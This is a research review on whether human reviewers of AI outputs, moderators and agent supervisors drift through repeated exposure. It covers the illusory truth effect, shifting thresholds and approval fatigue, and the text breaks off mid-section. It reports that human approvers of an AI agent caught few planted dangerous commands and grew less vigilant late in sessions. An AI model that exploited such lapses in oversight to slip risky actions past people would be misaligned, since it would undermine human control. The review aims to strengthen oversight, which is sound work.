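# Are human overseers changed by prolonged exposure to what they monitor?

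## Who reviews AI outputs and what it means for a reviewer to change

Companies that build or use AI systems rely on people to check what those systems produce. Some compare a chatbot's answers and mark the better one. Others try to provoke a model into bad behaviour before its release, remove harmful posts from a social network, or approve the commands an AI agent is about to run. Here, "reviewer" means anyone whose job is to judge content or AI outputs. Reviewers' judgements help decide which outputs reach the public and, in many cases, what developers train the next model on.

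The arrangement assumes that reviewers stay much the same while they work, but they read a great deal of false, persuasive or manipulative text and might slowly take on the views or standards they were hired to catch. Researchers have hardly tested this on AI reviewers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes how little empirical work exists on the psychological effects of testing AI models for harmful behaviour and, drawing on what happened to content moderators, warns that prolonged exposure may alter personal belief systems. The direct evidence supports little more than that possibility. Further evidence has to come from similar kinds of work, and how well it applies to AI reviewers depends on what each kind of reviewer does all day.

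### The people who do the reviewing

Raters spend most of their time reading. In a common task, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use large numbers of these choices to train the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The work is often part-time and hurried. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median workweek was 29 paid hours, at a median wage of $15 an hour. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those working to an estimated time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The sample is small and the union has an interest in the results, but they suggest that many raters judge quickly and outside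 their competence. This may be changing at the top of the market. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), specialists are displacing basic annotators and advertisements for PhD-level raters are now fairly common, while more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their work when Meta ended a contract in February 2026.

Red teamers look for a model's faults by deliberately attacking it in conversation. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious actor, draws harmful output from the model, documents it and starts again, sometimes for hours. A tester might adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to find out whether the model will produce racist material. Red teamers have the closest contact with the material of any reviewers because they write one side of the conversation themselves.

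Moderators mainly watch content. Pendse and colleagues cite workloads of thousands of graphic images or videos a day. A moderator who reviews 3,000 in an eight-hour shift has less than ten seconds for each.

People who supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, often do little more than click. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers using the company's coding agent face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day through permission prompts, and users approve 97% of the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they evidently can push back when there is something to read. These brief contacts add up, as Anthropic separately put the average user's time with the tool at 20 hours a week. Most of these people did not seek a job in oversight but oversee the agent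 as part of using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this dual role wears down the abilities it requires.

Platforms are replacing human moderators with AI, which is shifting the balance between these groups. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The company had announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and a new round of trust and safety cuts followed in Asia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). At Meta, language models have already taken over half of all human review requests, and the company plans to have them handle nine in ten for certain content types by the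 end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta (2026) says it wants AI to do the repetitive review of graphic content, while people evaluate the AI and keep the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

Moderators have the longest record of prolonged exposure of any group here, so evidence about them is useful even where no AI was involved. The moderators who remain are also becoming AI reviewers. They will probably see less repetitive material and more of the cases that software could not settle, and those cases may well be more persuasive.

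### Four ways a reviewer can change

Exposure here means contact with the material under review, whether measured in items, repetitions, hours or conversations. It could change a reviewer in at least four ways, which people tend to conflate when discussing the subject.

- Adoption: the reviewer comes to believe a claim, or to use a framing, that they were meant to catch. Press reports from 2019 describe moderators who took up conspiracy theories from the videos they reviewed.
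- Standards shift: the reviewer comes to need more evidence, or less, before flagging an item. A rater who used to mark flattery as a fault lets it pass after a thousand flattering answers.
- Identification: the reviewer comes to side with the person, group or system they are watching. A tester who has talked with one model for months starts to take its part against the company that built it.
- Loss of attention or skill: the reviewer notices less. A developer approves the sixtieth command of the afternoon without reading it.

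Lost attention differs from the other failures because a tired reviewer misses manipulation without believing it. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It is more likely that they had stopped reading the prompts than that exposure had persuaded them dangerous commands were fine.

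The figures call for some caution because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points rather than tracking anyone as they tire. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, the example shows why it matters whether a reviewer is tired or has come to agree with the material. A break might restore a tired reviewer but would do nothing for one who has been persuaded. Fatigue also lets through bad items of every kind, whereas a reviewer who has adopted a particular claim should make confident mistakes, mainly on items that contain it.

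### Telling a moved threshold from a duller eye

A shift in standards and a loss of attention can cause the same fall in the number of bad items a reviewer catches. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell them apart. It treats every item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that the item is bad. Bad items give more evidence on average than good ones, but both kinds vary, and in the simplest version the amounts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence is above a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer distinguishes bad items from good ones, wherever the threshold lies.

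Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of bad items and 10% of good ones. Converting each rate to its position on the standard bell curve and subtracting gives d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. If the reviewer then requires half a standard deviation more evidence before flagging, both positions drop by 0.5, to 0.78 and −1.78, and the rates fall to about 78% and 4%. The difference is still 2.56, so the reviewer tells bad items from good ones as well as before but has become more lenient.

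A different reviewer might reach the same 78% by losing a full standard deviation of sensitivity, with the threshold still midway between the curves:

| | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Threshold up by half a standard deviation | 78% | 4% | 2.56 |
| Sensitivity down by one standard deviation | 78% | 22% | 1.56 |

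To tell whether reviewers have become worse at spotting harmful material or more willing to approve material in general, a study has to record their decisions on harmless items as well as harmful ones. The Anthropic experiment reported only the dangerous commands, so its fall from 17% to 5% could reflect either change.

A raised threshold is also easy to mistake for good work. In a queue of 1,000 items, 100 of them bad, a reviewer might at first miss 10 bad items and wrongly flag 90 good ones, so half of all flags are correct. After the threshold rises, the reviewer misses 22 and wrongly flags about 34, so 70% of flags are correct. A manager who tracks only the share of correct flags would see an improvement, even though the number of misses has more than doubled.

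Standards also shift like this in practice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie or declare both bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. Individual voters, whom the site identified by network address, showed about the same rise. During 2024, however, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Voters had become harder to satisfy but, as far as one can tell, no worse at ranking the answers.

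Here voting became stricter over time, probably because AI in general was improving and people's expectations rose with it. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so time spent on the site cannot be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues also allow that voters may have scrutinised answers more closely, which is not quite the same as holding a higher standard. We cannot tell from these votes whether a reviewer whose queue keeps getting worse becomes more lenient by the same mechanism.

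### Manipulation and learning

Some changes of mind are improvements. A moderator who removes posts about a drug's side effect might look up the trial the posts cite and find that they were right. The moderator now disagrees with the rulebook because the evidence shows it is wrong. Manipulation, by contrast, relies on methods such as repetition, flattery or persistence, which would work equally well if the claim were false. An employer who sees only that a reviewer has stopped flagging certain posts can't tell whether the reviewer was persuaded by evidence or manipulated.

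A study of whether reviewers change needs items with known correct answers or, where there are none, a baseline taken before exposure. The planted commands in the Anthropic experiment meet the first need, because approving one was a mistake whatever the tester thought. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a small-scale annotation project on a rhetorical construction in research papers. One annotator noticed that exposure affected their own judgements, and the plan is for future annotators to begin with short sessions, which would capture some judgements from before heavy exposure. Each person needs their own baseline because thresholds can differ widely. In the same project, four people coded the same 151 items for straw-man arguments, and their counts ranged from 7 to 42. With differences that large, we can learn very little about how a veteran has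 changed over the years by comparing them with a newcomer.

A baseline can show that a reviewer has changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. For example, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let more actions through automatically than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. The automatic approvals alone would look like complacency. Combined with the more frequent interruptions, they may instead reflect skill, since these users have perhaps learned where problems start. To tell which explanation is right, we would need a record of which interruptions were warranted.

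On matters of taste or offence, where no fact settles the answer, whether a change in a rater's judgement is a problem depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several roles. If raters extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, any drift from those views is an error, even when the rater has the better argument. If raters supply evidence about some fact, drift towards the truth is welcome. If they stand in for the public as members of a representative pool, exposure is itself a problem, because someone who has read ten thousand hateful posts no longer reacts as the public does, however sound their judgement has become.

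### What an ideal study would need

The ideal study would have random assignment, real reviewers and months of exposure. Without random assignment, researchers cannot tell whether the work changed people or whether certain kinds of people stayed while others quit. Students and volunteers lack the training, rulebook and fear of a bad performance score that might protect real reviewers or make the effects worse. An hour-long study could miss an effect that builds up over months, and any effect that appears within the hour could fade by the next morning.

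A moderation company could run such a study by randomly assigning new employees to queues heavy in one of two false claims. It would ask them beforehand what they believe about both claims, then place seeded test items in their queues for half a year. These items have a known correct answer but look like any other item. Each group would serve as the comparison for the other.

None of the studies described here has all three features. Chatbot Arena's data span months, but its voters are members of the public who were not assigned to the task. The Anthropic testers were paid professionals, but they worked for a single session. This gap exists partly because employers hold the data. Pendse and colleagues note that many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements and that red teamers often have to keep their findings inside the organisation.

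## Experiments on repeated false claims, including with professional moderators

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, met two of the three conditions for an ideal study. They recruited working moderators and randomly assigned the claims each one saw beforehand, but the experiment lasted only part of a shift. They were following up the press reports of moderators who adopted conspiracy theories, and suspected the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement truer because they have met it before. Psychologists have studied this effect in the general public since 1977, so the moderators' results can be compared with a large body of findings.

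### Why a repeated claim seems truer

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the original experiment. Participants judged plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false (that the capybara is the largest marsupial), and came back for two more sessions, in which half of the statements were repeats. They rated the repeats as truer each time, whether or not they were true. In most experiments since then, people first read or rate some statements, then judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the difference between the ratings of old and new statements.

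The most common explanation is processing fluency, meaning how easy a statement feels to take in. Reading a claim once makes it easier to read again, and the reader notices the ease but not where it comes from. In everyday life ease is a fair guide to truth, because a statement that fits what we already know is both easier to follow and more likely to be right. So the reader takes the ease as a sign that the claim is true. If this explanation is correct, other things that make a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which a legible font or easily understood speech made statements seem truer without any repetition.

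Referential theory starts from memory instead. A reader of a claim about capybaras and marsupials already has some notion of both. The first reading links those notions, and the second strengthens the links. The reader then judges the claim true because its parts fit together in memory. On this account, one statement makes another seem truer only if both connect the same things in a consistent way, so shared words aren't enough. The two explanations are compatible, since well-linked notions may be what makes a sentence easy to read.

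Neither explanation requires identical wording. This matters for AI review because a language model can phrase the same false claim in many ways. In the few experiments that repeated a statement's meaning in other words, the effect was at least as large as with exact repetition.

### How large the effect is and what changes it

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with strong results were overrepresented, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Here g is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If both sets of ratings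 follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement is rated truer than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

The average hides large differences between studies. These are the results for the conditions that bear most on reviewers:

| Condition | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
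| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| First task: only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| First task: something unrelated to truth, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| First task: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No cue about whether a claim is true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Cue that a claim is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
| No general warning before the first reading | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
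| General warning that some claims are false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

Much of what moderators see is probably closer to headlines than to trivia. With an effect size of 0.17, a repeated headline is rated truer than a new one only about 55% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the social media format may make readers more wary. They also note that studies using headlines did not always choose ones whose truth was hard to guess, and the effect is weaker when people already have a firm opinion.

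On average, cues that a particular claim was false reversed the effect, so that people rated the repeated claims as less true than new ones. Telling people afterwards which claims had been false worked very well, while simple labels had no reliable effect, though both findings rest on a handful of results. A moderator who hears back from a fact-checker may therefore be less likely to come to believe a false claim than one who only sees a label on the post.

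Every reviewer knows that their queue contains falsehoods, so the experimental condition closest to their situation is a general warning. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) call warnings an effective strategy, and Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020) found that the effect of repetition was more than twice as large among people who had received no warning. The warning still helped three to six days later, but only if it came before the first reading. However, Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without warnings after accounting for the studies' other features.

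Jalbert and colleagues provide the better evidence that a warning can work, because they compared warned and unwarned people within the same experiments. Ye and colleagues compared studies that differed in many other ways, and for 162 of their 366 results they could not tell whether participants had received a warning before the first reading. They also suggest that a warning adds little when participants are already judging truth. A warning seems to help in some settings, but not reliably.

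Paying people for accuracy does not seem to help either. Mattavelli and colleagues list it among the conditions under which the effect persists. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports that another team offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy, found no difference, and got the same result when they repeated the experiment with frequent reminders of the bonus. This is weak evidence against the idea that fear of a bad performance score would protect real reviewers, although the risk of losing a job is a much bigger incentive than a $1 bonus.

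### The experiments with moderators at TaskUs

In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, 199 moderators took part during a shift at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that moderates content for large technology firms. Most were in India or the Philippines, and all had at least three months on the job. Each moderator saw 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true, and rated how interesting they were. After some questionnaires, the moderators rated the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

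They rated 45.3% of the new headlines as true and 48.5% of the repeated ones, a rise of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. The abstract describes the 7.1% as the increase in belief after exposure to false claims "while working as moderators", but the figure covers true and false headlines together, and the exposure came from the experimental task rather than the moderators' own queues.

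Repetition raised headline ratings by 0.10 points overall on the six-point scale and hardly changed the 0.66-point gap between true and false headlines. This looks like a shift in standards rather than a loss of sensitivity. The moderators could still tell true from false about as well as before, but they needed less convincing to call a familiar headline true. However, the change in the gap was −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.07, which cannot rule out a modest loss of sensitivity.

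This would be an unusual shift in standards, because it applied only to headlines the moderators had seen before, compared with new headlines they rated in the same sitting. A moderator who changes in this way becomes more lenient only towards repeated claims, so a planted test item containing a new false claim would not reveal the change.

The harm from this shift toward accepting headlines depends on how much of the moderator's queue is false. If half of the items are true, the extra true headlines that a moderator accepts roughly offset the extra false ones. But if nearly all of the items are false, as they may be for someone who handles reports of misinformation, almost all of the extra headlines accepted are mistakes.

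Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Among those who rated interest first, repetition raised the ratings of false headlines by 0.11 and 0.12 points, respectively. The increase among moderators was similar, at 0.10 points for all headlines, so there is no sign that their training or experience protected them. Analytic thinking did not reliably protect people either.

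The second experiment tested a remedy, the accuracy-first question, which asks people to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it. Of another 239 moderators, 134 were randomly assigned to rate the first 16 headlines for interest, as before, and 105 to rate them for accuracy. In the interest group, repetition raised the ratings of false headlines by 0.09 points. In the accuracy group, the effect was 0.15 points lower, or slightly below zero.

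The result agrees with the two public samples, where the same question lowered the effect by 0.14 and 0.16 points, but it is much less precise, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the survey platform did not record which group they had been in. The repetition effect was also weaker this time. In the interest group, it was 0.06 points for true and false headlines together, with an interval that included zero.

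These experiments are the most direct evidence we have that repetition affects people who review content for a living, but they involved far less exposure than months of moderation. The moderators saw each repeated headline once before being tested in the same session. All the headlines were about COVID-19, which the moderators had probably already read a lot about. If they had seen some of the "new" headlines elsewhere, the experiment would understate the effect. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google, and both companies would benefit from a cheap remedy. However, the team registered its analysis plans in advance and published its data.

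### More repetitions, wilder claims and distrusted sources

A moderator may see a popular false claim hundreds of times. Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement more than once before the test, so their average doesn't cover this kind of repetition. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked a week later how true the statements were. Ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions, but by smaller amounts, and the largest increase came when people saw a statement for the second time.

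Hassan and Barber's curve was roughly logarithmic. If it continued, a statement would need about 780 showings to gain twice as much as it gains from 27. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that Lin and colleagues' single repetition may have captured more of the effect than one would expect. Hassan and Barber used only true statements and showed all the repetitions in one session, whereas a moderator sees a claim repeatedly over months.

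Repetition can also make people believe a claim less. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Some readers took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, so they believed the claim less. Reviewers who are looking for manipulation might react the same way when one source keeps repeating a claim. It is less clear that they would react this way when the claim comes from hundreds of unconnected accounts.

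The press reports about moderators concerned conspiracy theories, which most people find far less plausible than trivia. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested 296 people on both. They paired each conspiracy claim with a false trivia statement that people had found equally plausible. One pair matched a claim about mind-control devices in vaccines with a wrong definition of a hurricane. Repetition raised the average truth rating of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. An earlier study found an effect about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy claims, but it did not match the statements for plausibility.

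Repetition therefore makes conspiracy theories seem more believable too, but only very slightly. The average rating after the repetition was still well on the "false" side of the scale, so a single repetition clearly does not make sceptics believe them. The effect is also smallest for claims that people find extremely implausible, perhaps because nearly everyone rates them at the bottom of the scale regardless. If moderators really did come to doubt that the Holocaust happened, as some have said, either small shifts built up over a long time or something other than repetition influenced them, such as the persuasiveness of the videos or the views of colleagues.

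However, repetition can make a claim more believable even to people who disagreed with it beforehand. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this effect in people who accept climate science. In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) found that repetition also raised people's confidence in their judgements of truth, whether or not the claim was true, although this effect weakened over time. This could matter for moderators, who have less reason to look up a claim or ask a colleague when they feel sure.

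Reviewers might discount familiarity because they know that much of what they read comes from unreliable sources. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. They showed 527 people 60 statements about invented products. A bright red frame marked some statements as advertising, a blue frame marked others as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no source. Advertising made up 60% of the statements for half of the participants and 20% for the other half.

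After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the same statements and 60 new ones, this time without labels. They rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. Whether a statement had come from an advertisement or a study made no significant difference, and neither did the amount of advertising people had seen. People evidently do not adjust automatically for a dubious environment, even when experimenters label the dubious items in red.

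Reading advertisements is only partly comparable to moderating content, because readers know that an advertisement can be accurate. In other experiments reviewed by Bell and colleagues, researchers told participants that every statement they had seen was false, and participants then treated familiarity as a reason to doubt a statement. A red teamer who has asked a model to invent lies might be in that position. Most reviewers see a mixture of true and false statements, so they are more like the participants in the advertising experiment.

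### Whether moderators judge truth as they work

Moderators were less affected by repetition when they first judged the headlines' accuracy than when they first rated how interesting the headlines were. Their actual job is to apply policy rules, which is neither task, so how susceptible they are to repetition at work depends on which of the two that job more closely resembles.

In the interest task, repetition affected moderators about as much as it affected the public. Moderators might have been protected by a habit of considering accuracy, since their job is to check posts against objective criteria. If they have that habit, they didn't apply it in this task. The result doesn't show what they do in their own queues, because the instructions had directed their attention away from accuracy. However, Lin and colleagues, citing earlier reporting, say that moderators may not always make accuracy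 their main concern when they decide.

The answer probably differs from rule to rule. A moderator who enforces a ban on false health claims has to consider whether a post is true, but one who checks the same post for threats, nudity or slurs can decide correctly without doing so. Ye and colleagues counted sorting statements into categories among the tasks unrelated to truth, and the effect for that group of tasks was 0.42, compared with 0.10 for judging truth. By that standard, much of moderation resembles the interest task.

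The same goes for AI review. Raters judge truth when they check an answer's facts, but not when they pick the friendlier or clearer of two answers. A red teamer who wants to know whether a model will produce a racist argument has little reason to consider whether each sentence is accurate. All of this is inference from the task descriptions, since none of these experiments had a group apply a moderation rulebook in the first phase. Adding such a group to Lin and colleagues' design would test this inference fairly cheaply.

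### How long the accuracy-first question protects

A moderator may not see a claim again for days after judging it, so protection that lasts only for a session would be of little use. Lin and colleagues tested only within a session. So did *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020), which used news headlines. In its first experiment, the difference between judging interest and judging truth was not statistically significant, but it was in the second, which had more than twice as many participants.

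Summaries of the research disagree about whether the protection lasts over longer periods. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) reports that it was still intact after two days, while Ye and colleagues write that it disappears after about two days. Both draw on *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020). Its results support Warren, with a qualification that he also gives.

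Brashier and colleagues asked students to rate statements for either interest or truth, and later to rate the truth of those statements and new ones. A quiz at the end showed which facts each student knew. Someone who knew that the cheetah is the fastest land animal, for example, had the knowledge to reject the claim that it is the leopard. One experiment ran in a single session with 68 students. Another, with 89 students, left two days between the ratings. These are the average final ratings of false statements on a six-point scale, where a higher number means "truer":

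| First task and delay | Student knew the fact: new / repeated | Student did not know it: new / repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Rated interest, same session | 2.66 / 2.95 | 3.93 / 4.07 |
| Rated truth, same session | 2.44 / 2.32 | 3.87 / 4.02 |
| Rated interest, two days | 2.67 / 2.87 | 3.96 / 4.10 |
| Rated truth, two days | 2.61 / 2.52 | 3.91 / 4.08 |

A two-day delay made no visible difference. Judging truth first removed the effect in both experiments, but only when students knew the relevant fact. Without that knowledge, it failed to protect them even within the session, so there was no protection that could fade over the two days. Ye and colleagues also cite Nadarevic and Erdfelder's *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* (2025), but that work is mainly about how recognising a statement affects its perceived truth.

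The evidence of fading comes from an earlier pair of experiments. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no illusory truth effect when people judged the same statements twice, ten minutes apart. The effect appeared when the judgements were a week apart. According to Brashier and colleagues, people could not work out from what they knew whether the statements in that research were true.

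Asking people about accuracy first can protect them for at least two days against falsehoods they know enough to reject, but these experiments do not show what happens after that. For claims people cannot check against their own knowledge, any protection is gone within a week.

The studies conflict on whether such claims get any initial protection. Brashier and colleagues found none. In a second experiment, however, Bell and colleagues had 519 people judge the truth of the product statements when they first saw them, and the effect disappeared, even though the brands were invented and nobody could have known anything about them. Bell and colleagues favor the explanation that people sometimes remember their own verdict on a statement and rely on that rather than on its familiarity. Such memories fade, which would fit the return of the effect after a week.

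The number of items may explain part of the conflict. Lin and colleagues asked for 16 first judgements, Bell and colleagues for 60, and Brashier and colleagues for 100 in the experiments that separated known from unknown facts. Verdicts may be harder to recall when there are more of them. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is right, a moderator who makes thousands of decisions a day could not rely on remembered verdicts and would need to know the subject.

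Memory also makes it harder to identify resistant reviewers. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, people differ more in their susceptibility when tested on the day of exposure than when tested at least a day later. This may be because some people still remember that day where they saw a statement, and so discount its familiarity. A moderator who does well on a same-day test could therefore be about as susceptible as everyone else a week later.

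Students who first rated how interesting the statements were gave higher ratings to repeated falsehoods even when they knew the right answer. Hiring specialists would not be enough, then, unless the task made them use what they know. Asking about accuracy first does that, but it is least useful to reviewers who work outside their competence, a common complaint in the union survey of US data workers.

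## Experiments on how a reviewer's standards shift

Reviewers can come to tolerate material without believing it. In four experiments, the psychologists Effron and Raj showed people fake news headlines and told them that the headlines were false. People still judged a headline less unethical to share if they had seen it repeatedly, according to PsyPost's *Repeatedly seeing fake news headlines reduces ethical disapproval towards them* (2020). In three of the experiments, they were also more inclined to like and share it. A moderator who changed in this way would still say that a false post was false, so an employer who tested only beliefs would miss the change.

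This tolerance could develop in two main ways. One is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure weakens the emotional response. A moderator who was furious at the first racist joke may feel little at the five-hundredth, and people tend to condemn things less harshly when they are less angry about them. The other is relative judgement, in which people compare each item with those they have just seen. The same joke seems milder after an hour of death threats than after an hour of holiday photos.

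Range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025) discuss in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, makes the second idea more precise. It holds that a judgement combines an item's position between the mildest and most extreme items with its rank among all of them. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and a reviewer sees an item at 45. If half of the queue comes from the upper half of the scale, and severity is spread evenly within each half, 45% of items are milder. If only 6% of the queue comes from the upper half, about 85% are milder. A reviewer who gives position and rank equal weight would place the same item at 45 in the first queue and at about 65 in the second.

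### When bad items become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their first study, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue, each for half a second, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the spectrum. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The first group's judgements stayed the same, but the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Six more studies varied the task:

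| Variation | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | More dots called blue |
| Instruction to stay consistent, with or without a bonus | 91 | More dots called blue |
| Sudden fall in the share of blue dots | 37 | More dots called blue |
| Share of blue dots rising from 6% to 50% | 22 | Fewer dots called blue |
| Threatening faces becoming rare | 48 | More faces called threatening |
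| Unethical research proposals becoming rare | 84 | More proposals rejected |

The last study is closest to a reviewer's work. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had rated for how ethical they were. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

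The regression coefficients that Levari and colleagues report do not give a simple measure of how far the students' standards moved, but they suggest that money helped a little. When the five most consistent students stood to win $10 each, the coefficient for the shift was about 30% smaller than with no instruction. Asking students to be consistent without offering money did not help, and their coefficient was larger than with no instruction.

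The samples were small and came from one university, but other teams have found the same pattern in some cases. It does not appear in every case. Albrecht and Spektor cite research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so people's existing beliefs about a category may affect how readily they expand it.

These results predict that raters will become stricter as a model improves. As manipulative answers become rare, raters will start to flag mildly flattering ones. This fits what happened on Chatbot Arena, where voters became harder to satisfy as AI improved. The study with a rising share of blue dots suggests that if manipulative answers become more common, raters will let more borderline ones through. That prediction rests on 22 students judging colours, so it needs to be tested on text.

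### Why feedback can reverse the effect

Earlier research on searching for rare objects found the opposite. In a simulated baggage check, people missed a far larger share of the guns and knives when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the direction of the shift depends on whether people are told after each answer if it was right.

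In one online experiment, 60 people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and 51 were kept for the main analysis. Everyone did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. After 200 dots, the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the Harvard studies. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and even missed some of the bluest. Sensitivity hardly changed, so the change was mainly in people's threshold for calling a dot blue. In a pilot, the shift was about twice as large with feedback as without it (1.2 against 0.6 standard deviations). A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had done the task with feedback first did not become more willing to report a target when the feedback stopped.

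Lyu and colleagues suggest that people react to whatever they can observe about their own performance. The table applies this to a reviewer who at first catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Each threshold shift is assumed to be half a standard deviation.

| Queue of 1,000 items | Bad items missed | Good items flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bad, original threshold | 50 | 50 | 500 |
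| 60 bad, original threshold | 6 | 94 | 148 |
| 60 bad, lower threshold | 2 | 205 | 263 |
| 60 bad, higher threshold | 13 | 35 | 82 |

When bad items become rare, reviewers may try to correct an error they never made. A reviewer without feedback notices only that their flags have dropped from 500 to 148, and may conclude that they have become careless and start flagging more. A reviewer with feedback learns of 94 wrongful flags and only 6 misses, and may conclude that they flag too much.

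The lower threshold also makes progress harder for the employer to see. In this example, the number of bad items has fallen by 88%, but the number of flags has fallen by only 47%. With the higher threshold, flags fall by 84%, which is close to the actual drop in bad items, but the reviewer misses more than a fifth of them.

Feedback seems to shift reviewers' standards more reliably than a lack of feedback does. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who received feedback became less willing to call a lesion diseased when disease was rare. Without feedback, the shift towards calling more lesions diseased was not statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar result for fingerprint examiners, who missed more rare targets with feedback and showed no shift without it. Professional experience doesn't appear to prevent such misses.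 *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals who check identity documents also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.

### Whether people accept a gradual decline

In all of these experiments the mix of items changed, but an AI system could also get worse gradually, with each version slightly more flattering than the last. The best-known experiments on gradual decline are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), and at least one of them has failed to replicate.

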